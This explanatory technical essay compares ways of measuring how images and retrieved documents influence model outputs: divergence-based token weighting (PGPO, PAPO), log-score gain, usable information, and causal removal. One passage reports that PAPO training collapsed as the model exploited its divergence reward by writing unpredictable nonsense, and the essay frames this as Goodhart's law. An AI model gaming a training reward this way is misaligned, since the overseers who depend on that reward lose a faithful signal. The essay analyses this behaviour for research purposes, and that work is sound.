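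| Training method | 3-billion-parameter model (%) | 7-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.30 | 35.97 |
| GRPO | 43.77 | 50.90 |
| DAPO | 43.84 | 52.69 |
| VPPO | 45.31 | 54.08 |
| PGPO | 46.00 | 54.70 |

Ye and colleagues say that PGPO improves the models by 18.7% on average. This figure is the gain in percentage points over a model with no reinforcement learning, and most of it comes from DAPO alone. The token weights add 2.0 to 2.2 points to DAPO, and PGPO scores 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than VPPO. The second pass makes training take about 10% longer, but giving DAPO the same extra time raised its average by only 0.09 points.

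PGPO's results also depend on its settings. With the threshold at 0.6 instead of 0.4, the smaller model scored 56.11% on MathVerse, compared with 58.76% for plain DAPO and 62.06% for PGPO's best result. Reducing the weight of low-scoring tokens helped more than increasing the weight of high-scoring ones, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving less weight to words that would appear with any image.

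### The claim to measure exact bits

Ye and colleagues also claim that the score represents "the exact bits of information contributed causally by the image". They derive it from conditional mutual information, which is the average divergence over images and the text written so far, by keeping only the term for one image and one position.

The first step requires the comparison output to be an average of the with-image outputs, with each image weighted by how likely it is to have led to the words already written. Ye and colleagues call their text-only output "visually-marginalized", which implies such an average, but they produce it by hiding the image. The second step is to choose one of the many single-input formulas that have the right average. Ye and colleagues argue for the divergence over entropy reduction with the familiar arguments about negative values and reversed answers.

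The word "causally" refers to hiding the image, which is an intervention on the model. Intervention is a different idea from information and needs a separate defense. The numbers that PGPO uses in training are estimates from one token, in nats, which the method then compresses and rescales, so they are not exact bits. The accuracy results support using the scores to guide training but are not evidence for or against the theoretical claim.

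### How the scores of single tokens add up

The rule that the divergence adds up over the parts of an answer also applies to the tokens of a response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so for any response y

log2 (P_x(y) / P_0(y)) = Σ log2 (P_x(token | earlier tokens) / P_0(token | earlier tokens))

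Averaging the left-hand side over responses drawn from P_x gives the divergence of the whole response. On the right-hand side, averaging each term over the possible next tokens gives the divergence at that position, which is then averaged over the earlier tokens. So the divergence of the whole response equals the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over responses the model wrote with the image. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses this result to measure how much two language models differ.

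The responses used in the average must come from the model with the image. Suppose the model names an animal and then a color. With the photograph, the animal is "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1. Without it, the two are equally likely, so the divergence for the animal is 0.531 bits. After "cat", the photograph makes the color certain, whereas without it two colors are equally likely, a divergence of 1 bit. After "dog", the photograph makes no difference to the color. The correct total is 0.531 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.431 bits. Averaging over responses written without the photograph would give 0.531 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.031 bits, because those responses mention cats less often. Using only the most likely response would give 1.531 bits.

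The sum also explains why a word can depend entirely on the image and still score zero. Suppose the model writes "cat" or "dog" and then the sound the animal makes. After "cat", "meow" is certain with or without the photograph, so the sound has a divergence of zero and the animal's name has all 0.531 bits. Yet if the photograph had shown a dog, the response would probably have ended in "woof". If the model wrote the sound first, the sound would have a divergence of 0.531 bits and the name would have none. Changing the order of the words changes how the total is divided between them but leaves the total the same.

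This arguably suits PGPO, because the credit goes to the word that first states a fact from the image rather than to later words that repeat it. But a low score for a late word in a long solution is not evidence that the word is unrelated to the image. This pattern also affects the average per token, which VPPO uses to compare whole responses. A response that describes the image and then reasons about it for a page has a lower average than one that stops after the description, even if their totals are the same.

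As a shortcut, Du and colleagues used the next-token divergence, which is the first term of the sum. Since no term is negative, it cannot exceed the divergence of the complete answer.

Amini and colleagues compared ways of estimating the total divergence. They used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, before and after it was trained to write positive film reviews. The divergence averaged 6.76 nats over 512 prompts. Estimates from one response per prompt had a standard deviation of 0.16 with the plain log ratio and 0.11 with the exact divergence at each position. The formula (r − 1) − ln r, applied to whole responses, gave an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. A response that was common before the training and rare after it makes r extremely large, and Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical errors in handling such values. PGPO applies the formula to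 single tokens, where the ratios are usually less extreme, so the problem should be milder. Amini and colleagues also note that calculating the exact divergence at each position does not change how running time grows. This weakens the case for using the formula, although memory may still be a constraint.

### Rewarding a large divergence

VPPO and PGPO use the divergence to distribute a reward that depends on the answer, whereas an earlier method, PAPO, rewards the divergence directly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed PAPO in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* after examining 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO and attributing 67% of them to misreading the image. PAPO blacks out a random 60% of the patches in each image and adds a term to the training objective that grows with the divergence between the model's outputs for the full and masked images.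 The idea is that a model that relies on the image should produce a different output when most of the image is missing.

| Model and baseline method | Baseline accuracy (%) | With PAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters, DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters, DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 |

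Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5% for PAPO, and 30.5% fewer perception errors. The largest gain is misleading, because the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO fell sharply late in training. When they stabilized that baseline with an entropy penalty, it reached 62.27%, and PAPO's lead shrank from 8.2 points to 0.9. Ye and colleagues, who used DAPO's best result from before its accuracy fell, also found PAPO 0.9 points ahead on the larger model.

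PAPO collapses when the divergence is given too much weight. At twice the recommended weight, the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 34.38%, compared with 47.92% using GRPO alone. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at a weight that did not make the smaller one collapse. Blacking out the entire image made the collapse happen sooner.

Wang and colleagues found that a collapsed model's solutions often began sensibly and then filled up with irrelevant words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the responses related to the question, and gave them scores about 18% lower than those of a model trained with GRPO. The divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token, and the outputs had become more random with both the full and the damaged image. They conclude that the model had learned to exploit the objective with unpredictable text. They also report that the "Implicit Perception Loss"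 dropped sharply, but they use that name for both the divergence and the training term built on it, so it is unclear whether the divergence fell or rose.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. A model can make the two outputs differ by using the image well, but also by writing nonsense that changes with the image. Because the divergence has no upper limit, training can always increase it further with such nonsense. The paper's formula may make this problem worse. It has the same form as PGPO's estimator but inverts the ratio, r = P_x / P_0, so its average over responses written with the image is not the divergence. In the cat-and-dog example it gives 0.272 nats instead of 0.368. More seriously, a response that is 1,000 times as likely with the full image contributes 992 nats, where the log ratio would contribute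 6.9. If the code follows the printed formula, training rewards extreme ratios far more than it would with the divergence.

The best remedy was to penalize the entropy of both outputs, which discourages unpredictable text. With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model reached the 61.66% in the table. Penalizing only the output for the full image gave 61.12%, and a stronger pull towards the original model gave 60.42%. Penalizing only the output for the damaged image delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. At the highest weight on the divergence, even penalizing both outputs failed.

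PGPO is less exposed to this problem. A large divergence cannot give a positive advantage to a response with a wrong final answer, and the weights within a response always add up to the same total. Ye and colleagues report stable training without an entropy penalty.

### Removing one word from a sentence

Readers find "The reporter who the senator who Mary met attacked ignored the president" difficult, and a common explanation in psycholinguistics is that they must remember several unfinished clauses at once. Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, estimate this load by applying the same calculation to BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words. At each point in a sentence, they hide each earlier word in turn, compute the divergence between BERT's predictions for the rest of the sentence with and without that word, and add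 up the results.

Sentences with clauses nested in this way averaged 303 bits in total, compared with 251 for similar sentences without nesting. The measure also improved predictions of reading times in all five datasets that Kajikawa and colleagues tried.

However, the totals do not measure how much information the reader holds in memory. BERT predicts each missing word separately, so Kajikawa and colleagues treat the upcoming words as independent, which they call a strong assumption. For the response that names an animal and its sound, this method would give 0.531 bits for each word and a total of 1.06, twice the correct amount. Adding the results for different hidden words is also an approximation, because two earlier words may carry the same information about what comes next. To avoid both problems, Kajikawa and colleagues suggest measuring the divergence between predictions made with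 all the earlier words and with none of them, but this would require a probability for every possible continuation without any context.

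## The view that only movement towards the truth counts

The divergence does not depend on the correct answer. If a photograph moves a model from even odds to 90% confidence in "cat", the divergence is 0.53 bits whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Many machine-learning researchers therefore measure how much the input raises the probability of the correct answer. On this view, an input informs a model only if it improves the model's predictions, and a photograph that makes the model confidently wrong misinforms it, however much the output changes.

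### The log-score gain

For a question whose correct answer is y*, the log-score gain is

gain = log2 P_x(y*) − log2 P_0(y*)

In the example above, the gain is 0.848 bits if the animal is a cat and −2.322 bits if it is a dog.

These numbers can be understood through betting. Suppose two people start with the same amount of money and bet all of it on the animal at the same odds. One divides the money between "cat" and "dog" in proportion to P_x, and the other in proportion to P_0. If the animal is a cat, the person using P_x ends up with 1.8 times as much money as the other, and the logarithm of 1.8 is 0.848. If it is a dog, the person using P_x ends up with a fifth as much as the other.

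The correct answer can differ between photographs that produce the same output. Let T be the true distribution of answers, for instance the shares of cats and dogs among all the photographs for which the model outputs 0.9 and 0.1. The expected gain is then

Σ T(y) log2 (P_x(y) / P_0(y))

Bringing T(y) into the ratio splits the logarithm in two:

log2 (P_x(y) / P_0(y)) = log2 (T(y) / P_0(y)) − log2 (T(y) / P_x(y))

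Averaged with the weights T(y), each part becomes a divergence:

expected gain = D(T || P_0) − D(T || P_x)

The gain is positive if the model's output has a smaller divergence from the truth, T, with the input than without it.

If T equals P_x, the last term is zero and the expected gain is D(P_x || P_0). This is Roche and Shogenji's result again, that the divergence is the expected gain calculated from the model's own probabilities. Whether the gain is real depends on calibration, meaning, for example, that the animal is a cat in 90% of the cases where the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. With only two possible answers, the expected gain equals the divergence only if the model is calibrated in this way or the input changed nothing.

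Suppose the model is overconfident and only 70% of those photographs show cats. The expected gain is 0.7 × 0.848 − 0.3 × 2.322 = −0.10 bits. The photographs have raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 70%, but its log score has got worse because it is too confident when it is wrong. It would need to be right 73% of the time to break even. This matters to someone who bets at the model's odds, but it may not matter to someone who only wants its most likely answer.

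The two measures differ most when the model's answer flips. Suppose again that the model gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 without the photograph, and "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9 with it. The gain is log2 9 = 3.17 bits if the animal is a dog and −3.17 bits if it is a cat. The table shows the average gain over many such flips.

| Share of the animals that are dogs | Expected log-score gain (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
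|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.17 | 2.54 |
| 90% | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.54 |
| 10% | −2.54 | 2.54 |
| 0% | −3.17 | 2.54 |

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, derive the same identity for vision-language models, for questions with one reference answer. Their "visual information gain" is the per-token gain in that answer's log score, measured against a baseline with a blurred image rather than no image. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, with a question about what is on the floor near a red towel. The reference answer describes a white cat next to its bowl. The matching photograph scored 0.923, one of a differently colored cat scored 0.409, and one of a dog scored −0.520.

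The reference answer is wrong for the dog photograph, so the model was right to give it a lower probability, and the negative score does not mean that the photograph misled the model. The log-score gain measures movement towards the reference answer, which is movement towards the truth only if that answer is correct for the input.

### Usable information

A log-score gain depends on the model as well as the input, since a poor model may gain nothing from a clear photograph. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantity for a whole family of models, written V, which could be every linear model or every setting of the weights in a particular neural network. Each model f in V gives a probability distribution over answers, written f[x], for any input x, and also gives one for a null input ∅, which carries no information about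 the answer.

Xu and colleagues compare the best that the family can do with and without the input:

H_V(Y) = lowest average of log2 (1 / f[∅](Y)) over all f in V

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of log2 (1 / f[X](Y)) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last line is the usable information, also called V-information. Here Y is the correct answer, such as the animal in the photograph, whereas in the earlier sections it was the answer the model gave.

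The family must meet a condition called optional ignorance. If a member can output a distribution, the family must also contain a member that outputs that distribution for every input, including the null input. A neural network can usually be made to ignore its input in this way by setting some of its weights to zero. The condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, because a model that receives the photograph can always ignore it and do as well as a model that doesn't receive it.

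If the family contains every possible function, the best prediction for each photograph is the true distribution of answers given that photograph, and the best prediction without a photograph is the average of those distributions. Each P_x then equals T and P_0 equals P_avg, so the average gain, the average divergence and the mutual information are equal. With a smaller family, usable information can be well below the mutual information.

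### Scoring single examples

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single examples to find which parts of a dataset are hard for a model. They train one copy of a pretrained model on inputs paired with correct answers, and a second copy, the null model, on the same answers with an empty string in place of every input. The pointwise V-information of a new example is the log probability that the first copy assigns to the correct answer minus the log probability that the null model assigns to it. The average over new examples from the same source estimates the usable information.

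Training a separate null model can make a large difference. Suppose nine photographs in ten show cats, the rest show dogs, and a model always gives the right animal a probability of 0.9. If the model gives each animal a probability of 0.5 when the photograph is removed, every photograph adds 0.848 bits. A null model trained on the answers alone learns that 90% of the animals are cats. Relative to its predictions, a cat photograph adds nothing and a dog photograph adds 3.17 bits, for an average of 0.317 bits. The remaining 0.531 bits come from knowing that cats are common, which the null model learns without photographs.

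The value for a single example can be negative even though the usable information cannot. A negative value means that the null model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the model with the input did. The model with the input can still answer correctly. If the photograph lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.7, the gain is −0.36 bits, but "cat" remains the most likely answer.

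A negative value can also indicate a wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues ranked examples from CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. "Cynthia chewed.", which CoLA labels ungrammatical, had one of the lowest scores, −3.51 bits. The researchers suspect the label is wrong, since "chew" does not always need an object.

Their best-known result concerns a dataset of tweets that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The text contained 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use to predict the label. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. A model could therefore do well on this dataset mostly by recognizing those words, and might miss hate speech that avoids them.

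They also checked whether the offensive words were useful only because they revealed a tweet's sentiment. They used a conditional version of the measure, which gives the sentiment to both copies of the model, and the words still added 0.482 bits.

These figures depend on both the tweets and BERT. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, repeated the test with DistilGPT2, a small language model, and found 0.649 bits in the full text and 0.563 bits in a set of offensive words. The words account for 87% of the usable information for DistilGPT2, compared with 68% for BERT.

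### Prompts in place of training

Training two copies of a large model takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the training with two prompts. One contains a few example inputs with their correct answers, followed by the new input. The other contains the same answers with the inputs left blank. The score is the difference between the model's log probabilities for the correct answer after each prompt.

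The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was right on all of the CoLA sentences in the highest-scoring fifth and on none in the lowest-scoring fifth. This is weaker support than it looks, because the score and the accuracy both depend on the probability of the correct answer. The scores also changed somewhat with the examples in the prompt. Across all the models and datasets, scores from different sets of examples had an average correlation of 0.55.

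The prompting version drops the theory's search for the best member of a family, so the average can be negative. The model also has little evidence of how common each answer is, because the prompt contains only four or eight answers. The result is better described as one model's log-score gain between two prompts than as usable information.

### Why processing can create usable information

Processing an input cannot increase its mutual information with anything else, a theorem called the data processing inequality. Someone who has the original input could run the same processing on it, so the processed version gives them no additional information.

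This argument assumes that the observer can run the processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. To an observer with unlimited computing power, the encrypted text contains as much information as the plain text. A language model cannot break the code, so the encrypted text gives it almost no usable information about, for example, the topic of the message. Decrypting the text creates usable information without changing the mutual information.

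A smaller example shows where the argument fails. In the earlier example, two coin tosses decide whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog and which animal the caption names, and the question is whether they agree. Together, the photograph and caption determine the answer, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. One simple family of models scores the photograph and the caption separately, adds the scores, and converts the total into a probability. The totals for the two matching pairs, cat-cat and dog-dog, always have the same sum as the totals for the two mismatched pairs. As a result, no model in the family can do better on average than giving even odds every time, and the usable information is zero. If a program first compares the photograph with the caption and records "same" or "different", the same family can predict the answer perfectly, and the usable information rises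 to 1 bit. This increase is possible because the program followed by one of these models is not itself a member of the family.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, while Zhang and colleagues say there is no violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about words, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and no such theorem holds for usable information, which is a different quantity.

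Engineers have a practical reason to want a measure that processing can raise. Doctors use software to remove noise from scans, although the processed scan cannot have more mutual information with the diagnosis than the raw data. *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (Lu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes usable information as a measure of medical image quality. In simulated tests with magnetic resonance images, usable information broadly agreed with a standard measure of how well an observer distinguishes images with a signal from those without one. It also kept responding to differences when the standard measure was close to its maximum.

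Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea beyond a single question and answer in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules and a short learning algorithm, without any human games. By Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the algorithm determine everything that follows. Finzi and colleagues propose a quantity called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike usable information, it does not require choosing in advance what the data should predict.

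Usable information is also limited, because it describes the best model in a family rather than the model someone is using. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper on Hume and causal learning, illustrates this with two systems that learn whether to report a signal as it is or reverse it. Both store the correct rule and state it when asked, so a suitable family could recover the same 1 bit from either. One system applies the rule and makes no mistakes, but the other always reports the signal as it is, so it is wrong whenever the rule is to reverse it. A researcher has to score each system's answers to find this difference.

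### Rewarding progress towards the right answer

Researchers now use log-score gains to evaluate the steps of a model's work. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) uses a separate language model to compute the correct answer's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the answer is, after each step in a chain of reasoning. It calls the average drop in perplexity the chain's "information gain".

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, use the gain to train models that look things up while answering a question. They reward a search query if the documents it finds raise the log probability of the correct answer. They also call this reward information gain, but state in a footnote that it is not a Shannon information gain.

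Liang and colleagues use a swap test, which replaces the real documents with documents from searches for other questions instead of removing them. With a reward based on this comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 43.0% of questions correctly on average over seven benchmarks. With a reward based on comparison with an empty context, it answered 40.3%, the same as with no such reward. They attribute the difference to length, since removing the documents also makes the context much shorter.

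Liang and colleagues give an example that is hard to reconcile with the view that only progress towards the truth counts. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model searched sensibly and found a passage stating that construction lasted from 1887 to 1889. The passage is accurate and answers the question, but the gain was −0.24 nats per token. With irrelevant documents, the model already gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.84 per token, which fell to 0.66 with the right document. Liang and colleagues think the other dates in the passage caused the drop.

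They deal with such cases by ignoring gains and losses smaller than 0.5 nats and reducing larger losses to a tenth of their size. When they applied losses in full, the model learned to avoid searching and its average accuracy fell to 39.1%.

A passage can also help a model that could have reached the same answer more easily without it. *Dr. Free* (2026) addresses this in a method for generating practice questions for search models. The method rewards a question according to how much more likely the correct answer is with the full evidence than with the most helpful shortcut, such as the question alone.

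### The reply from defenders of the divergence

The divergence can be computed without an answer key, which matters for captions, summaries and other tasks with no single correct answer. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) uses the same log ratio as the log-score gain, but for the model's own answer. The divergence and the log-score gain are both averages of this ratio, the first over answers drawn at random from P_x and the second over correct answers.

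The "correct answer" in usable information does not have to be true either, so the quantity measures progress towards the truth only if someone supplies true answers. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They used GPT-5-mini to decide whether to select each product, and treated its decision as the correct answer. They then trained another model to predict that decision with and without the text of the listing. After the release of ChatGPT, the usable information in the listings rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. This means the text had become a better guide to what GPT-5-mini would choose, whether or not its choices were good.

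Defenders of the divergence also want to detect inputs that mislead. The log-score gain is negative for some of these, but it can miss others. Suppose the animal is a rabbit, and the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.1 with and without the photograph. Without the photograph, the model gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1. With it, the model gives "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.8. The gain is zero because the probability of the correct answer has not changed, while the divergence is 2.1 bits. Averaging can also hide an effect, as in the table of flips, where the average gain is zero if half the animals are dogs. Someone investigating whether forged documents can sway a model would want to know about both cases.

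In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that progress towards the right answer does not show that a model used the evidence it found. A model may guess the answer from memory, search for confirmation, and earn a full reward even though its reasoning did not depend on the search results. This objection applies mainly to methods that compare successive steps, because the model's own reasoning can raise the probability of the answer between one step and the next. It is weaker against a comparison that changes only the documents.

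Their method, CIPO, directly rewards the influence of the evidence. It compares the log probability of the reasoning and search query that the model wrote after reading a passage, with the passage visible and with it hidden. Guo and colleagues show that the expected reward, before they adjust for length, is the divergence. They tested CIPO on seven question-answering benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model. The F1 score measures word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers.

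| Reward used in training | Use of supporting evidence (%) | Use of irrelevant evidence (%) | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 21.9 | 11.3 | 0.372 |
| Influence of the evidence | 48.5 | 28.9 | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7 | 9.1 | 0.504 |

Rewarding influence alone more than doubled the use of supporting evidence, but it did the same for irrelevant evidence. The model became selective only when training also rewarded correct answers.

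## The view that the divergence measures causal influence on the model

On a third view, the divergence measures how much removing an input, such as a photograph, affects the model's output. By removing it, the researcher intervenes on the model, much as a doctor intervenes by giving a patient a drug. The size of the effect need not be an amount of information, and an input can have information about the output without affecting it.

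Suppose a model receives photographs of cats and dogs in equal numbers, each with a caption that names the right animal 90% of the time. The model always identifies the animal from the photograph and ignores the caption. A person who sees only the captions can predict the model's answers with 90% accuracy, so the captions have 0.531 bits of mutual information with the answers, even though changing a caption never changes an answer.

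### Cutting a wire

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treat each cause as a wire running into the thing it affects. To measure the influence along one wire, they imagine cutting it and feeding the loose end random values drawn from the cause's usual distribution, independently of the other wires. They define the strength of the influence as the divergence of the original behavior from the behavior after the cut.

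For a photograph x and other inputs z, the output after the cut is an average over substitute photographs x′:

P_cut(y | z) = Σ p(x′) P(y | x′, z)

A researcher can estimate this with a swap test, by replacing the photograph with many others and averaging the outputs. The researcher has to average the outputs before computing the divergence, because the divergence for a single substitute can be infinite. This happens in the example if the photograph shows a cat and the substitute shows a dog, since the model goes from certainty about one answer to certainty about the other. The average output over many substitutes is 0.5 for each answer, which gives a divergence of 1 bit.

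Janzing and colleagues proved that this strength has two parts:

strength = I(X; Y | Z) + D(P(Y | Z) || P_cut(Y | Z))

The first part is the conditional mutual information. The second part, averaged over the other inputs, is zero if the photograph is independent of them, and the influence then equals the conditional mutual information. Otherwise the influence can be larger.

In an extreme case, the caption always matches the photograph and the model is asked whether they differ. A flawless model always answers "no". Because this answer never varies, it has zero entropy and therefore no mutual information with anything. After the cut, half the photographs no longer match their captions, so the model answers "no" only half the time and the strength is 1 bit. A causal reading of PGPO's scores would therefore not by itself make them Shannon information.

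### What should replace the missing input

When inputs are related, the result of removing one depends on what the researcher replaces it with. For example, a researcher could test the model that ignores captions by removing the photograph and keeping the caption. In conditional removal, the substitutes are photographs that occur with the same caption, nine-tenths of which show the animal it names. In unconditional removal, they come from the whole collection, which is half cats and half dogs.

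| Source of substitute photographs | Divergence if the caption was right (bits) | Divergence if it was wrong (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the same caption | 0.152 | 3.322 | 0.469 |
| The whole collection | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The photograph adds 0.469 bits for someone who has already read the caption. Its influence on a model that doesn't use captions is the full 1 bit. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the second part of the strength and equals the information the caption gives about the photograph.

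Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for unconditional removal. They were responding to a confusion about SHAP, a popular program that divides a model's output among its inputs, or features. SHAP's creators defined removal conditionally, but conditional averages are hard to compute, so the program approximated them with unconditional ones. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum think the definition was wrong and the unconditional averages were the right ones to compute.

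They distinguish a feature of the world from the value entered into the model. In the world, captions and photographs are related because people write captions to fit photographs, but a researcher can change either input without changing the other. For a question about the model, the only causal relation that matters is that the inputs produce the output. Fixing some inputs by intervention leaves the rest with their usual distribution, so a removed feature should be drawn from that distribution, without conditioning on the features that remain.

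They illustrate the mistake with a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. The inputs always match and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. With conditional removal, SHAP's method assigns 0.25 to each input, although the function never uses the second. With unconditional removal, it assigns the full 0.5 to the first input.

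Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum also tested both methods on linear models, taking each feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Unconditional removal came closer to these values, but this cannot settle the dispute, because unconditional removal gives exactly that formula for a linear model. Someone who favors conditioning would not accept the formula as the true contribution.

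### Describing the model or describing the data

The main objection to unconditional removal is that it creates inputs that could never occur. A random substitute may pair a photograph of a bridge with the question "What color is the dog's collar?" The model's answer to such a pair may reveal little about how it handles sensible ones. Conditional removal avoids such mismatches, and it is also the only kind that makes the outputs with and without the input consistent as probabilities.

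Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between conditional and unconditional removal depends on whether one wants to describe the data or the model. In their example of describing a model, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should mention only features that the bank's model uses. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by importance and set up to ten of them, in order, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from unconditional removal.

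One experiment tested how well conditional removal describes the data, using measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then fitted a linear model with lasso, which keeps few features and tends to pick one gene from each related group, not always the right one. Conditional removal spreads credit over the whole group, and ranking genes this way found more of the 40. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer it, since the fitted model is only a tool for finding them.

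A different model could solve the same problem. Elastic net, a fitting method that shares weight among related features, did about as well with unconditional removal. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

Conditional removal can even give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received some of the credit because it is related to the features the model did use. This is an error in an account of how the model works, but it could be a useful warning to an auditor who suspects that a model uses other features as a stand-in for race.

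By this reasoning, researchers should use unconditional removal to find out whether a vision-language model uses its image, and conditional removal to find out what the image adds to the question. Unconditional removal can still produce strange inputs, such as a question paired with an image that doesn't suit it. Drawing substitutes only from photographs that suit the question reduces this problem, but it also conditions on part of the context.

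### Removing one input at a time

Both kinds of removal can mislead when a researcher tests inputs separately. Suppose a model receives two identical copies of a photograph. Conditional removal of either copy gives a divergence of zero, because the other copy determines its contents. The researcher would conclude that neither copy matters, although removing both gives a divergence of 1 bit.

Unconditional removal can fail in the same way. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues describe a decoder that receives several copies of one binary digit and outputs the majority value. With three copies, replacing one with a random digit doesn't change the output. Replacing two leaves the output correct three times in four, which gives a divergence of 0.415 bits, and replacing all three gives 1 bit. A language model given the same fact in three documents may behave similarly.

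The opposite error occurs with an exclusive-or, where the output depends on whether two inputs differ, as in the earlier coin-toss example about whether the photograph and caption agree. Removing the photograph gives a divergence of 1 bit, and so does removing the caption. These add up to 2 bits, but the answer has an entropy of only 1 bit, so the two figures are not shares of a total, although each is correct for the removal it describes.

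### Shapley averaging

One response is to divide the total among the inputs using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. A researcher starts with no inputs, adds them one at a time and records each one's contribution to the total. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

In the table, an input's contribution is the amount by which adding it reduces the remaining divergence. The total is 1 bit in every row.

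| Case | Photograph alone (bits) | Caption alone (bits) | Photograph's Shapley value | Caption's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two always match, and either would do | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The question is whether they agree | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model ignores captions, conditional removal | 1 | 0.531 | 0.734 | 0.266 |
| The model ignores captions, unconditional removal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

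The Shapley values always add up to the total, so the copies no longer get zero and the exclusive-or no longer gets 2 bits. But the first two rows have the same values, even though either input is enough in one case and both are necessary in the other. In *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, Jansma (2025) criticizes Shapley values for failing to separate such cases. The last two rows show that the averaging also doesn't settle whether to condition.

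A Shapley value does not reliably identify irrelevant inputs either. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) consider a chain in which each variable is a noisy version of the one before, and the outcome depends on the last. The first variable adds nothing to a prediction once the last is available, but it still gets a positive Shapley value because it improves the prediction in orderings where it is added early. With unconditional removal, an input can also get a value of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

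A variant called MinShap scores an input by its smallest contribution instead of its average. It handled the chains correctly in simulations by Raskutti and colleagues. But it gave zero to every input when inputs mattered only in combination, because each contributes nothing when it is added first.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced, keeps apart the cases that Shapley averaging merges. It divides the information that two inputs give about an output into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either input, and unique information (U) from only one of them. Synergistic information (S) is available only from both together. For a photograph X and a caption Z,

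I(X, Z; Y) = R + U_X + U_Z + S

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives two further equations for vision-language models:

I(X; Y) = R + U_X

I(X; Y | Z) = U_X + S

As the last equation shows, conditional removal misses copies because it measures unique and synergistic information but not redundant information. Two copies have 1 bit of redundancy, and the exclusive-or has 1 bit of synergy. For the model that ignores captions, the caption adds nothing once the photograph is known, so U_Z and S are both zero. The redundancy is then 0.531 bits, and the photograph's unique information is 0.469 bits.

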